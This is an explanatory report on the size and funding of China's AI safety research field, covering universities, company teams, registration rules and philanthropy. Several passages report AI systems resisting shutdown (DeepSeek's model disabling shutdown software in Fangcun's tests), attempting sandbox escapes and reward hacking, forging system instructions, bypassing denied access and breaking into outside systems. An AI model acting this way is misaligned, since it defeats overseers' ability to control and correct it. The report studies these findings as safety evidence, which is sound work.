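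Seniority also matters more in a system centred on the state, which Corvino writes in ChinaTalk is inevitably more "credentialed and hierarchical" than an independent one. The Party has extensive control over university administration, staffing and research priorities, according to a study that Elmgren and Guest quote, and university presidents are generally Party officials. A university can therefore expand its safety research quickly when the leadership favours the subject, but a young researcher whose concerns don't match the leadership's has less protection.

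The close connection to the state helps people who want to change policy. Singer and colleagues describe academics as a main channel for policy ideas to reach the Chinese government, and professors often advise senior leaders. A doctoral student working for Xue may get their research to officials sooner than they would at a small charity in Berkeley, but they would probably have to present it in terms that officials accept.

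### How Britain and the United States differ

In Britain and the United States, people can make a career of AI safety outside academia. Apollo Research in London, and METR, Redwood Research and Palisade Research in California, employ people to study dangerous AI behaviour full-time. Chinese researchers know these organisations well. At the launch of the Tsinghua hub, Labenz saw slides that showed the logos of all four as prior work and inspiration.

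Independent groups can also pursue ideas before anyone influential takes them seriously. Corvino became interested in AI safety in 2019, when much of what is now mainstream still sounded like science fiction. He writes that a young Western researcher can still join a small non-profit and spend years on a question that neither Washington nor the leading AI companies consider important. China has almost no groups like these, partly because independent funding is scarce.

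The Western arrangement also has weaknesses, since a few people with an unusual idea have to convince a wealthy donor and may lose their jobs if the donor loses interest. A professor at Fudan has a salary whether or not safety is fashionable, and can train new researchers every year. Labenz credits Chinese academia with taking up AI safety faster than American academia did.

These different careers make interest in safety harder to see in China. An American who leaves college to work on loss of control may be listed on the staff page of an organisation that works only on that problem. Someone in Shanghai with the same motive is more likely to be a doctoral student in computer science who has written two papers on deceptive models and one on making chatbots faster.

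## Do Chinese AI companies employ people to work on safety?

Chinese AI companies need staff to control what their models say, because they can't launch a public chatbot without satisfying the regulator. Far fewer employees seem to study whether a model could deceive its makers or help someone build a weapon. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is reportedly the first leading Chinese developer to create a department for that work, which was reported only in October 2026.

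The evidence on company staff comes from job advertisements, news of reorganisations, technical papers, and what regulators and customers demand.

### What companies need for registration

Public AI services that could shape opinion or mobilise people must register with the CAC. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* lists the main requirements. The company writes a safety assessment of more than 100 pages on its training data and security measures. It compiles at least 10,000 blocked terms covering the regulator's 31 listed risks. It must also show that its model can handle sensitive questions, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that companies use 20,000 to 70,000 questions for this. A model can fail by answering a forbidden question or by refusing an ordinary one.

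This work requires people who know which political subjects are sensitive, and engineers who can change a model's answers while keeping it useful. The engineers' skills would transfer to frontier safety, where a model has to refuse questions about nerve agents but still help with chemistry homework.

The CAC's list has more than 6,000 entries, including 67 from Alibaba, ten from Huawei and three from DeepSeek. One vendor that prepares applications told ChinaTalk that writing the documents for a large model takes 15 working days. If one person spent that long on each of 6,000 entries, the writing would have taken about 360 years of full-time work since registration began. Many entries probably took less, because vendors charge noticeably less for simpler products such as recommendation algorithms. So the paperwork alone can't employ many people. Most compliance jobs must be in testing models,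 filtering their output and keeping the lists up to date, and nobody seems to have counted those jobs.

### Firms that sell safety as a service

A start-up with five employees faces the same requirements as Alibaba, and some vendors sell smaller companies help in meeting them. ChinaTalk's writer contacted several vendors through Taobao, China's largest shopping site, pretending to represent students who had adapted one of Alibaba's models. The vendors quoted between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000) for a service that generates content.

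The vendor writes the application while the customer improves the model. The CAC then takes two to five months to review it. Some vendors refund the fee if the CAC rejects the application, and others revise the documents until it passes. A rejected company may have to start again, which can delay a launch by up to a year. Many local governments offer subsidies to registered companies that can cover the fee, though registration is usually only one of the conditions. The people who prepare these applications are experts in paperwork, and they could do the job well without considering whether AI is dangerous.

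Larger firms sell technical services too. RealAI, whose chief scientist is Zhang Bo, tests models against attacks, filters content and monitors systems after launch. It also publishes research, and ChinaTalk says its services cover interpretability and loss of control. BotSmart helps with registration and tests models for "ideological alignment", using its own model to judge their answers. Baidu, ByteDance and NetEase have built similar services, often by extending their existing cybersecurity products.

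Some of this business concerns severe risks. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) has said that it uses NetEase's services to test its models for dangerous capabilities before release. Counting only a developer's own staff can therefore miss people who do safety work on its models. The size of the market is unknown. RealAI wouldn't tell ChinaTalk how many customers it had, and these firms also sell products unrelated to safety, such as BotSmart's text-translating pen.

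Fangcun AI, a Beijing company whose core members come from Tsinghua, is closer to the independent testing groups in Britain and the United States. In October 2026 it published 34 tests of how DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model behaves as an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. According to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests when warned of an imminent shutdown. The rate fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

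Fangcun took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. That makes its results more credible but leaves open who pays for the work. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, says that independent assessments can also help companies that use AI models. If enough of these companies buy assessments, a researcher interested in loss of control could earn a living doing them outside a university, but there is little sign yet of how many companies will.

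### ByteDance's new departments

In August 2026 ByteDance was reported to have created a large department that has "safety" in its name but mostly handles data. TechNode translates the name as "AI data and safety" and Cheng's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* translates it as "AI data and security", presumably because *anquan* can mean either. The department ranks alongside Seed, which develops ByteDance's models, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to run live streaming and platform responsibility at TikTok.

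The department buys, generates and cleans training data for all of ByteDance's main models and checks its quality. It grew out of a team of about 100 people, founded in 2023, that included some security and compliance staff. Cheng says the data organisation now has around 1,000 people. Counting them all as safety staff based only on the department's name would add more than twice China's entire frontier safety research workforce, estimated at about 470 full-time equivalents.

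Some of ByteDance's data staff did work on safety, though. ByteDance advertised a post in its Seed Global Data team for someone to follow safety research, design tests and trace problems back to a model's training. Similar advertisements for the data team, including Outscal's *Model Red-teaming Analyst*, were for jobs in Singapore. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. People in these jobs do safety testing for a Chinese company, but they work outside mainland China, so they don't count towards the Chinese total.

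The October announcement is much better evidence of frontier safety work. *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, says Seed told its staff about the new Alignment and Preparedness department in an internal email. The department will write rules for how models should behave, test and train models for safety, build safeguards and monitor risks. The risks it covers include AI agents that exceed their authority and the misuse of models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Seed moved its whole Responsible AI team into the department, along with some of the people who worked on chat models.

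The department's reporting line may matter as much as its name. Yan Lin, who heads it, reports directly to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed. Other Chinese developers have mostly put safety and alignment under company-wide compliance. Safety researchers who report to a compliance manager will probably be judged on whether products get approved. Reporting to the head of model development gives them a better chance of changing how the next model is trained.

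Seed is also hiring a small safety team. IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI* reports that Seed plans to recruit ten researchers at first, in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. Even if all ten worked in China, they would add only about 2% to the 470 full-time equivalents. The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* says Seed promised the team computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams. This could matter more than the number of posts, since few universities could offer as much.

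The size of the Responsible AI team is unknown. Its advertisements combined research with product work. One asked for a scientist to study how to make AI more reliable and trustworthy, and to contribute to company products on AI safety and ethics. Internexxus' *PhD Intern, Responsible AI* (2026) lists an internship for doctoral students at $60 an hour, with places in the United States, China and Singapore. So ByteDance was already offering students a way into safety research before it created the new department.

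### Alibaba, DeepSeek and the other developers

Alibaba has a team called AAIG that publishes on safety. Its paper *Oyster-I* (2025) argues that many safety methods treat every risk as an attack and respond by refusing. The team proposes "constructive" alignment, which tries to protect users and give them a helpful answer. This work is useful for a chatbot company but has little to do with controlling a very capable system. Another Alibaba group, the DAMO Academy, published work on that problem in January 2025. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the group had two strong models debate each other, which helped a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The method is meant for a future in which people must oversee systems that outperform them.

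More recent papers from several developers deal with reward hacking, in which an agent trained to score highly on a task may find a way to do so without doing the task as intended. For example, an agent might look up the answers on the internet if its sandbox (the closed environment in which it works) has a gap. Colville compared what Chinese companies disclosed about such behaviour in 2026.

| Company | What it has disclosed |
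|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its model reached the code-sharing site GitHub by other routes after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems |
| Alibaba | Its model Qwen3.8 tried to leave the sandbox to find answers; Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try |
| Z.ai | Its agents used the network access available to them to look for answers outside the test |
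| Moonshot | Its model Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems in early testing |
| MiniMax | Its models cheated when writing mathematical proofs and in training for realistic chatbots; it gave no information on escapes from the sandbox |

None of these companies has reported a model breaking out of a properly configured sandbox or harming someone else's systems. Colville warns against treating technical papers as an incident-reporting system, because Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

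These papers show that people at the companies watch for dangerous behaviour and try to fix it, but not that the companies employ safety researchers. An agent that crashes the training system or steals the answers causes problems for the engineers who train it, and they may well be the ones who wrote about it. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June 2026 that reward hacking is an unavoidable result of training a model hard towards an imperfect goal. Either a specialist in loss of control or an engineer trying to ship a coding assistant could have written that.

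DeepSeek's record is also mixed. It says it runs safety evaluations and tests its models against attacks, but Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the documents for its V3.2 model. *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, from the China Media Project's newsletter Lingua Sinica, reports that DeepSeek's own papers showed jailbreaks working on one of its models up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. The company said a separate "risk control system" solved the problem. Lingua Sinica still got accurate instructions for making explosives, drugs and poisons from DeepSeek's R1 with little effort, and similar results from an Alibaba chatbot.

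DeepSeek's later V4.1 Flash model did better than earlier V4 models in Fangcun's tests involving blackmail, access to dangerous tools and explicit instructions to allow a shutdown. Someone at DeepSeek probably worked on this, although some of the improvement could have come from better training in general.

There is less evidence about the other companies. Baidu sells safety services, so it must have staff who provide them. Ant Group, the financial technology company behind Alipay, tested DeepSeek's R1 with CAICT. They found that 6% of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new "content security risk". For Tencent, the evidence is mostly papers that its staff have co-written. Concordia AI reported in autumn 2026 that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages and that Moonshot had curbed its Kimi model's ability to help with cyberattacks. Someone at each company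 must have decided that a capability was too dangerous to release straight away, though not necessarily someone with a safety job title.

### What the companies promised

Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax, endorsed the AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. According to Concordia, they promised to give resources to dedicated safety teams, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, allow outside oversight, and advance frontier safety research, especially on agents and robots.

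*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) notes that this text closely resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the May 2024 Seoul summit. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign them at the summit, and by early 2025 Concordia counted three Chinese signatories. The Seoul text puts more emphasis on defining the level at which a risk becomes critical. Both sets of commitments are voluntary.

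CAICT asked the companies that endorsed the Chinese commitments to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and which data they used for testing. It may therefore have the best information on how many people these companies employ to work on safety. It planned to use the replies to write a guide to good practice, not to publish a list of staff.

Outsiders have to judge the promises by what companies make public, and that record is poor. In December 2025, Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reported that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had no public safety framework, a document that explains which risks a developer will watch for and how it will respond. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments a year and a half earlier and had indicated that it was preparing a plan for existential risk. All three companies received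 a D in that edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety index, in which no company scored above a C.

The reviewers praised China's national standards and its binding rules on labelling content and reporting incidents, which they thought made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones in some respects. By mid-2026 the failing grades no longer divided companies by country. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave them to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral.

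The companies' promise to set up dedicated safety teams is the hardest to check. Almost two years after they made it, the press described ByteDance's department as the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier laboratory. Other companies may have counted their compliance staff as a safety team, a natural reading of a commitment to *anquan*.

### Published results for 31 of 857 models

The most systematic evidence on disclosure is the October 2026 SemiAnalysis study, which covers models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Of the 857 models, 741 were meant for products and 116 for research, according to Arab48's report on the study. SemiAnalysis recorded when each model was released and whether the public could download it, then searched the model's documentation, release notes and technical reports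 for safety results.

SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it referred to a named model and gave a figure or a substantial finding, for example on harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had tested the model didn't count. The results were public by launch for only nine of the 31 releases that had any (3.6% of the total).

The Indian Express reports that 813 releases had no safety disclosure. The remaining 13 fall into neither group, presumably because their documents contained only general statements.

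The percentage may understate how much testing the companies do, because SemiAnalysis didn't apply a result for one model to its other sizes and versions. If a company released a model in eight sizes and published tests of only the largest, SemiAnalysis would record one result for eight releases, even if the company had tested them all. SemiAnalysis also warned against ranking companies by their percentages, because the companies name and count versions differently.

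Companies also do tests that they never publish. Any company that registers a chatbot has to test its answers and send the results to the regulator. CAICT tested 15 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". ChinAI notes that CAICT usually reports such results without naming the models. Readers therefore often can't use them to find out whether a particular model is safe.

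The study gives no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, but nobody has applied the same method to every American release, including the small and experimental ones. The American percentage would probably be higher, but it is impossible to say by how much.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities that covered cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding is harder to dismiss because it concerns the companies' most important models, so it doesn't depend on how anyone counts sizes and versions. But it covers only what the companies published, so the number of people testing for these dangers remains unknown.

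### Concordia's risk monitor

Outside tests help show whether companies' safety work is having an effect. Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform scores leading Chinese and foreign models on cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports the platform's early results. Over the previous year, the highest risk score of any model had risen by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had stayed at low risk throughout. Cyberattack risk scores for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models had risen sharply and then fallen.

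By the first quarter of 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it released a second version of the platform and reported that risk scores had risen several times over and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

The split between misuse and loss of control fits what Chinese companies hire for. Registration with the CAC gives them a reason to teach models to refuse harmful requests, but much less reason to check whether a model resists being shut down. Chinese hiring can't be the whole explanation, though, because the monitor also covers foreign models, whose makers don't have to register. Concordia measures how models behave, and a company with good safety researchers can still have models that do badly because capabilities improved faster than safeguards.

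### Would someone worried about dangerous AI want these jobs?

Most safety jobs at Chinese companies would probably disappoint a graduate who wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, not as a separate research priority. Several people its authors met blamed American chip restrictions, which leave less computing power for testing. That may be partly true, but Chinese companies have a commercial interest in ending the restrictions.

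Huawei's "safe" version of DeepSeek shows how content control and protection from harm can be part of the same job. According to *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Rules* (Jackson, 2025), Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained the R1 model to avoid toxic speech, incitement to crime and politically sensitive content. They reported blocking nearly all of 14 common types of threat and more than 40% of jailbreak attempts. The engineers learned a good deal about making a model resist manipulation, but they also made it less willing to discuss politics. A graduate who objected to the political restrictions would have had trouble doing the safety work without also working on them.

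Agents may give companies a reason besides regulation to hire for frontier safety. Customers won't give an agent access to their files if it ignores instructions or hides its mistakes. Seed made this argument when it announced its new department, saying that safety and alignment now determine whether models can be used on a large scale. Engineers at Alibaba or DeepSeek who try to stop agents from cheating are working on a problem that loss-of-control researchers also study, though the companies may drop the subject once their agents are reliable enough to sell.

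Company researchers also have less control over what they can publish. Z.ai's website used to list software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, which the company said were already public. Z.ai has since removed the list and says it will publish future findings through state databases. Someone who took a company job to warn the public about dangerous models would have to accept limits like these.

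ByteDance's ten vacancies are the clearest offer so far to people in China who want to do frontier safety research at a company. ByteDance will know how many people apply from Chinese universities and laboratories. That number would be better evidence of latent interest in safety research than any opinion poll, though some would no doubt apply for the computing power or the salary.

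## What keeps interested people out of the field?

The main obstacle seems to be a shortage of paid safety jobs outside universities, because Chinese law and donation habits leave independent groups with very little money. The evidence comes mostly from a few people who know the field well. Pay expectations and political caution also put people off, but they probably affect which safety work people do more than whether they care about the subject.

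In an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino argues that the bottleneck is "not ideological but material". People who care about AI risk can't earn a living from it, he says, and those around them still expect them to get a "real" job eventually. He rejects two claims he often hears. The first is that Chinese people are too optimistic about technology, and the Party too suspicious of foreign talk of doom, for anyone to take AI risk seriously. The second is that China has now embraced AI safety, a claim that resurfaces whenever Xi gives a speech on the subject.

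### Why Chinese donors don't pay for it

China has no equivalent of Coefficient Giving, a large American grant-maker, though it has plenty of people rich enough to fund independent safety groups. Corvino cites Forbes figures of 539 Chinese billionaires worth a combined $2.2 trillion, compared with 989 American ones worth $8.4 trillion, and thinks one or two of the Chinese billionaires could finance a sizeable field.

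He attributes this mainly to how the state regulates charity. Chinese charities multiplied after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, and corruption scandals badly damaged public confidence in them. The 2016 Charity Law gave them a clearer legal status and tax incentives, but required them to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. The government wanted private money for schools, hospitals and poverty relief without letting charities become independent centres of political organisation.

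Corvino supports this reading with Article 4 of the law, which puts charitable work under the Party's leadership. According to EconoTimes, lawmakers added that wording only in a 2023 amendment. It therefore can't explain much about earlier years, when safety groups were already short of money. The older duties to register and accept supervision are a better explanation, along with donors' caution about causes the state hasn't approved.

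The word "material" is also a little misleading. Researchers may lack money rather than conviction, but that is partly because the Party has made a political choice about who may set public priorities. More generous billionaires wouldn't remove that constraint, and they might hesitate to test it.

### Why foreign donors can't easily replace them

The Overseas NGO Law, also passed in 2016, may matter even more for AI safety. To operate in China, a foreign non-profit must either register an office there or file its temporary activities through a Chinese partner. The public-security authorities oversee both processes. Money for temporary activities must go through the partner's bank account, and the partner must record it separately. A foundation that neither registers nor files can't legally pay for activities in China.

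A Californian foundation that wanted to pay three graduates in Shanghai to study loss of control for two years couldn't simply send them the money. It would need a Chinese organisation willing to host the project and answer for it to the authorities. A university would be the obvious host, so the graduates would probably end up at the kind of institution the foundation had hoped to supplement.

The law seems to have greatly changed how Chinese non-profits are funded. Corvino cites Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, who found that many went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% of it at home. These percentages don't show whether Chinese donors replaced the foreign grants or the groups shrank when the grants stopped.

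Corvino thinks Beijing would be unlikely to allow large foreign grants to Chinese organisations even if it fully accepted the case for addressing AI risk. Nobody has tested this judgement with a large application, but it fits the purpose of the law, which was partly to limit the influence of foreign groups working on subjects such as human rights.

### How large is the funding gap?

Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, roughly 27 times as much. The Chinese figure matches the 151 billion yuan estimated in *Giving China 2024*, a report by Tsinghua's Institute for Philanthropy and Yishan Data. According to EconoTimes, that estimate covers donations of money and goods to social organisations and Red Cross bodies, so the two totals may not include exactly the same kinds of giving.

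Chinese and American donations differ in source as well as amount. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total and individuals 22%. In the United States, individuals gave 67%, foundations 19% and companies 7%. This matters for a field like AI safety because a company usually has to justify its donations to managers, shareholders and officials, while a rich individual can fund a cause that others find odd.

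Donors in China also favour established causes. Health received 37% of donations in 2023 and education 25%, and 70% of the largest philanthropists gave to education. Some of that money could still help safety research, since most of the leading groups are at universities. For example, a gift to a computer science department may fund a doctoral student's work on deceptive models, even if the donor has never heard of the subject.

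The general shortage of donations doesn't fully explain why independent safety groups are so rare in China. Corvino estimates that Western philanthropy gives AI safety between $250 million and $600 million a year. Total donations are 27 times smaller in China than in the US, so if Chinese donors gave safety the same share, it would receive between $9 million and $22 million. That would support 90 to 220 researchers at an illustrative cost of $100,000 each a year, including overheads. This comparison is rough because it treats all Western money as American, but China has far fewer people than that in independent safety groups.

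Scientific research alone received 14.6 billion yuan (about $2 billion) in donations in 2023. One per cent of that would be $20 million, near the top of the range. So China has enough charitable money to support a small independent field, but donors spend it elsewhere. The law is one likely reason. Another is that few donors may have heard a persuasive case for AI safety from someone they trust.

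EconoTimes notes that the available figures don't show how much independent safety groups receive, so Corvino's "basically no money" is an informed description rather than a measurement. He expects Western safety philanthropy to pass $1 billion by next year, once Anthropic and OpenAI have gone public and made their staff and investors richer. If he is right, the gap between Western and Chinese funding will widen even if Chinese donors give more.

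The state has not filled the gap with independent posts either. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* shows that all eight members CnAISDA listed at its launch were existing institutions.

### An insider's view from 2023

Money was already a complaint three years earlier. In April 2023, a writer living in China who used the name Lao Mein posted *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* on LessWrong, an English-language forum where many Western safety researchers write. Lao Mein found only one significant safety group, Anyuan (Concordia AI in English), which was then working to build the field. Only one group was doing technical alignment research, and its founder was paying for everything himself.

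That group, CSAGI, replied in the comments that a lack of funding had slowed it down. It was using mathematical logic to study what happens when an AI's understanding of the world changes so much that its original goals no longer make sense.

The reasons for CSAGI's lack of funding are less clear. Lao Mein wrote that the founder couldn't work out how to get Western non-profit funding. The Overseas NGO Law would be expected to cause this difficulty, although the post didn't mention it. Lao Mein also suspected a misunderstanding with Chinese members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has financed much Western safety work. Perhaps each side assumed that the other would already have been in touch if money were needed. One commenter then told CSAGI that these members had expressed an interest in funding it.

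If that was right, some money was available but nobody had made the introduction. Lao Mein thought the biggest problem was a lack of people who could deal with both Western effective altruists and Chinese engineers. Another commenter agreed this was a major bottleneck. A third said a team of about ten had been working in the field for several years and was short of money and, especially, talent.

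In the post, Lao Mein also blamed culture, writing that Chinese people penalise weird ideas more harshly and that many consider it childishly naive to go to college in order to change the world. Lao Mein therefore expected appeals to altruism to fail. A commenter who had grown up in China but left by 2015 disagreed, saying they knew many young Chinese people who wanted to do good. A Chinese magazine had recently interviewed this commenter about AI safety. The interview received more than 100,000 views on WeChat, and a few readers got in touch because they were interested in the subject.

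Both accounts are anecdotes, and another reader complained that the post offered almost no evidence. Lao Mein argued that there was still no field after five years of field-building, and predicted that there would be none in five more if nothing changed. Three years later Concordia counted 57 frontier safety papers in one month, so the prediction was wrong about research. It has held up better for independent organisations, which are still nearly absent.

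The way the field grew fits some of Lao Mein's advice. In the comments, Lao Mein said that people in China didn't find AI safety strange and were generally receptive to it, but soon forgot about it. Lao Mein said effective altruism was the strange part, and that AI safety would spread faster without it. Most of the growth since then has come from university computer scientists, who don't need to share effective altruism's philosophy to study jailbreaks or deceptive models.

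### Pay, family and the job market

Lao Mein's colleagues didn't usually deny that AI was dangerous. Most often, they said that the problem sounded interesting and that they would consider changing jobs if a company working on it "was paying a lot", then went back to work. Lao Mein's summary was that they knew what the problem was and just wanted "to be paid to solve it".

This seems to support Corvino strongly, but that depends on what "a lot" meant. Someone who would take a pay cut to work on safety has a strong interest in it, and someone who would move for the same pay has at least a mild preference. An engineer who wants a large raise may be no more interested in safety than in advertising, since most engineers would consider any reasonable job for a large raise. Lao Mein's account doesn't distinguish between engineers who would move for the same pay and those who would want a large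 raise.

Low pay may also carry a stigma. Lao Mein said that people despised volunteering, because they thought anyone whose time was worth something wouldn't give it away. If this view is common, a Chinese group would find it harder to start as many Western ones did, with volunteers or badly paid enthusiasts who hoped that a donor would notice them. A Chinese graduate who did this might look like someone who couldn't get a proper job.

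Corvino's remark about "real" jobs also suggests this, although he doesn't say whose expectations he means. Parents, classmates and future employers could all matter. Neither he nor Lao Mein offers evidence about families in particular. American parents would presumably also prefer their children to have a steady salary, but an American graduate can point to well-paid safety jobs in San Francisco, Washington or London.

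A tough job market could push people toward AI safety or away from it. Lao Mein noticed in 2023 that many bright students and recently laid-off researchers were eager to get into the "next big thing". That could bring them into the field if it offered jobs early enough. But someone afraid of unemployment is less likely to leave a secure post at a large company for a small group that may close in a year.

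Competition can also keep people working on the AI that worries them. Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) describes a post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who specialises in kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's calculations on its chips. Liu expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year. He keeps working because he thinks other companies would still develop models that end his career, so he feels he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

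Liu, for example, thinks seriously about how AI could go wrong but works on making it more capable. More funding for independent safety groups might not draw him into the field, because he worries most that a few companies will control the best models while everyone else has weak ones. He wants to prevent this by making the most advanced AI open and cheap. Many safety researchers would consider that a risk in itself, at least for models that could help someone build a weapon.

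### Is it the speculation or the politics?

Another alternative to Corvino's view is that Chinese researchers find AI catastrophe too speculative. Nathan Labenz reported in Cognitive Revolution that he asked a professor with many safety papers whether people around him read *AI 2027*. The professor said they didn't, and called it "too political". *AI 2027* is an American scenario, published in 2025, in which the United States and China race to build superhuman AI and China steals an American model.

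That answer is weak evidence of a distaste for speculation, because a Chinese academic could think superhuman AI plausible and still avoid a story in which his own government is one of the villains. Chinese researchers have also studied strange possibilities when they could run experiments, including whether models can copy themselves and whether models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

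Chinese researchers seem to prefer problems that engineers can work on. A Western commenter on Lao Mein's post, who had done business in China, similarly wrote that emotional appeals from Western intellectuals didn't persuade senior officials, but that the officials engaged readily with technical arguments about complex systems and unintended effects. People with this preference can do useful safety research. The preference would mainly deter those who want to work on long-range scenarios or moral philosophy, who would struggle to find a supervisor anyway.

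Political caution is harder to assess, because people who hold back out of caution rarely say so. Liu broke off a passage about communism, saying he feared it wouldn't get past the censors. He still published his fears about AI and inequality under his own name, and the post went viral. In his case, self-censorship affected a few sentences but didn't stop him from writing about the subject.

Some safety topics are clearly acceptable. At the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi said that safeguards against loss of control must improve faster, so a doctoral student who studies loss of control can quote him in a grant application. Labenz found that Concordia publishes risk scores for 47 Chinese and foreign models, in Chinese and English, without apparent difficulty.

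Other topics are more politically awkward. Schaefer argues in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that releasing open-weight models has become a geopolitical position for China. About 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, now build on Chinese ones. A young researcher who concluded that companies should stop releasing the weights of their most capable models would be criticising a national success. Yao and Zhang Yaqin were able to sign a declaration calling for delays to some releases, but they are among the best-known scientists in the country.

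American arguments for AI safety may make interested researchers more wary of the field. ChinaTalk's *10 Takeaways from Q3* reports that some Chinese researchers increasingly see American talk of safety as a way to contain China technologically. It cites a post in which Liu says he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI to everyone. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Chinese state media encouraged this suspicion by presenting American safety warnings as a hypocritical conspiracy and calling the problem "the American disease".

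A viral post shows that a view is popular with some readers, but not how many researchers hold it. Researchers who distrust American companies may also still care about safety. One who thinks that Anthropic wants to hold China back might work on safety so that China doesn't have to depend on American standards. Distrust is most likely to put off people who became interested through American organisations and would have to defend those organisations to colleagues.

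A safety field can exist despite hostility from political leaders, as it does in the United States. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, notes that Donald Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" in the same month that Beijing dismissed a slowdown as fearmongering. American safety groups carried on with private money. Chinese groups that lost official favour would have no comparable source of support, so the shortage of money and the political risk reinforce each other.

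### Telling "no jobs" from "no interest"

Corvino's argument relies on people he met in Beijing, and some of them may have exaggerated their interest out of politeness to a foreigner who cared about AI safety. Even if none did, we can't tell from these meetings whether China has 50 people like them or 5,000.

A few observations would help to separate a shortage of jobs from a shortage of interest.

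| What to look at | If jobs are scarce | If interest is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for a safety post and a similar post at the same employer | About as many good applicants for the safety post | Far fewer for the safety post |
| Pay needed to fill safety posts | The normal rate for those skills | A large premium |
| Safety authors who moved to other work after their doctorates | Many come back when safety posts open | Few come back |
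| An independent group that receives new money | It hires quickly | Its posts stay empty |

ByteDance could soon provide the first comparison, since it is hiring for its new safety team and also hires people to train models. The number of people with offers from both teams who chose safety would be more informative than the number of applicants for the ten safety posts.

The commenter who described the team of ten in 2023 said that talent was scarcer than money, which is some evidence that a shortage of jobs isn't the only obstacle. But that team needed people who understood both the Western safety field and China, and such people are rare no matter how many engineers are interested. The comment is therefore poor evidence about the supply of technical researchers.

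Chinese researchers abroad also partly test whether a shortage of jobs is the only obstacle, because some of them live near the jobs that China lacks. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, Chinese-trained researchers, most of them abroad, still knew less about safety research than American-trained ones. If jobs were the only obstacle, the gap might be smaller. But the groups were tiny, and visa rules or American employers' security concerns could also have kept some of them out.

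The growth in papers is the best evidence against the strongest versions of both explanations. Monthly output grew at least ninefold between 2023 and April 2026, while the rules on charities and foreign money stayed restrictive. Safety research can therefore grow quickly in China without philanthropy, because universities and state laboratories pay the salaries and state grants pay for some of the work. Corvino's claim is much more convincing if limited to careers outside those institutions.

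A rise of that size would also be unlikely if nobody were interested. Professors have some freedom to choose their subjects, and hundreds of people have co-written these papers. But some of them chose safety because it was funded or fashionable, so the papers don't show how many would choose it if another subject were equally well funded.

The same growth could worsen the shortage of jobs. If the 20 key university groups each take three new safety students a year, as in the earlier illustration, about 60 people will finish doctorates in safety every year. Even if all ten of ByteDance's posts were in China, they would be enough for only a sixth of one year's graduates. Some of the others will become professors or join the Shanghai AI Lab, and some never planned to stay in safety.

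The rest will have to leave either the field or the country. Students who started in 2024 and 2025, when output was rising fast, will mostly graduate towards the end of the decade. If many of them join product teams while safety posts attract many applicants, Corvino's account will have held for more than the people he happened to meet.

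## Which government policies and grants favour safety research?

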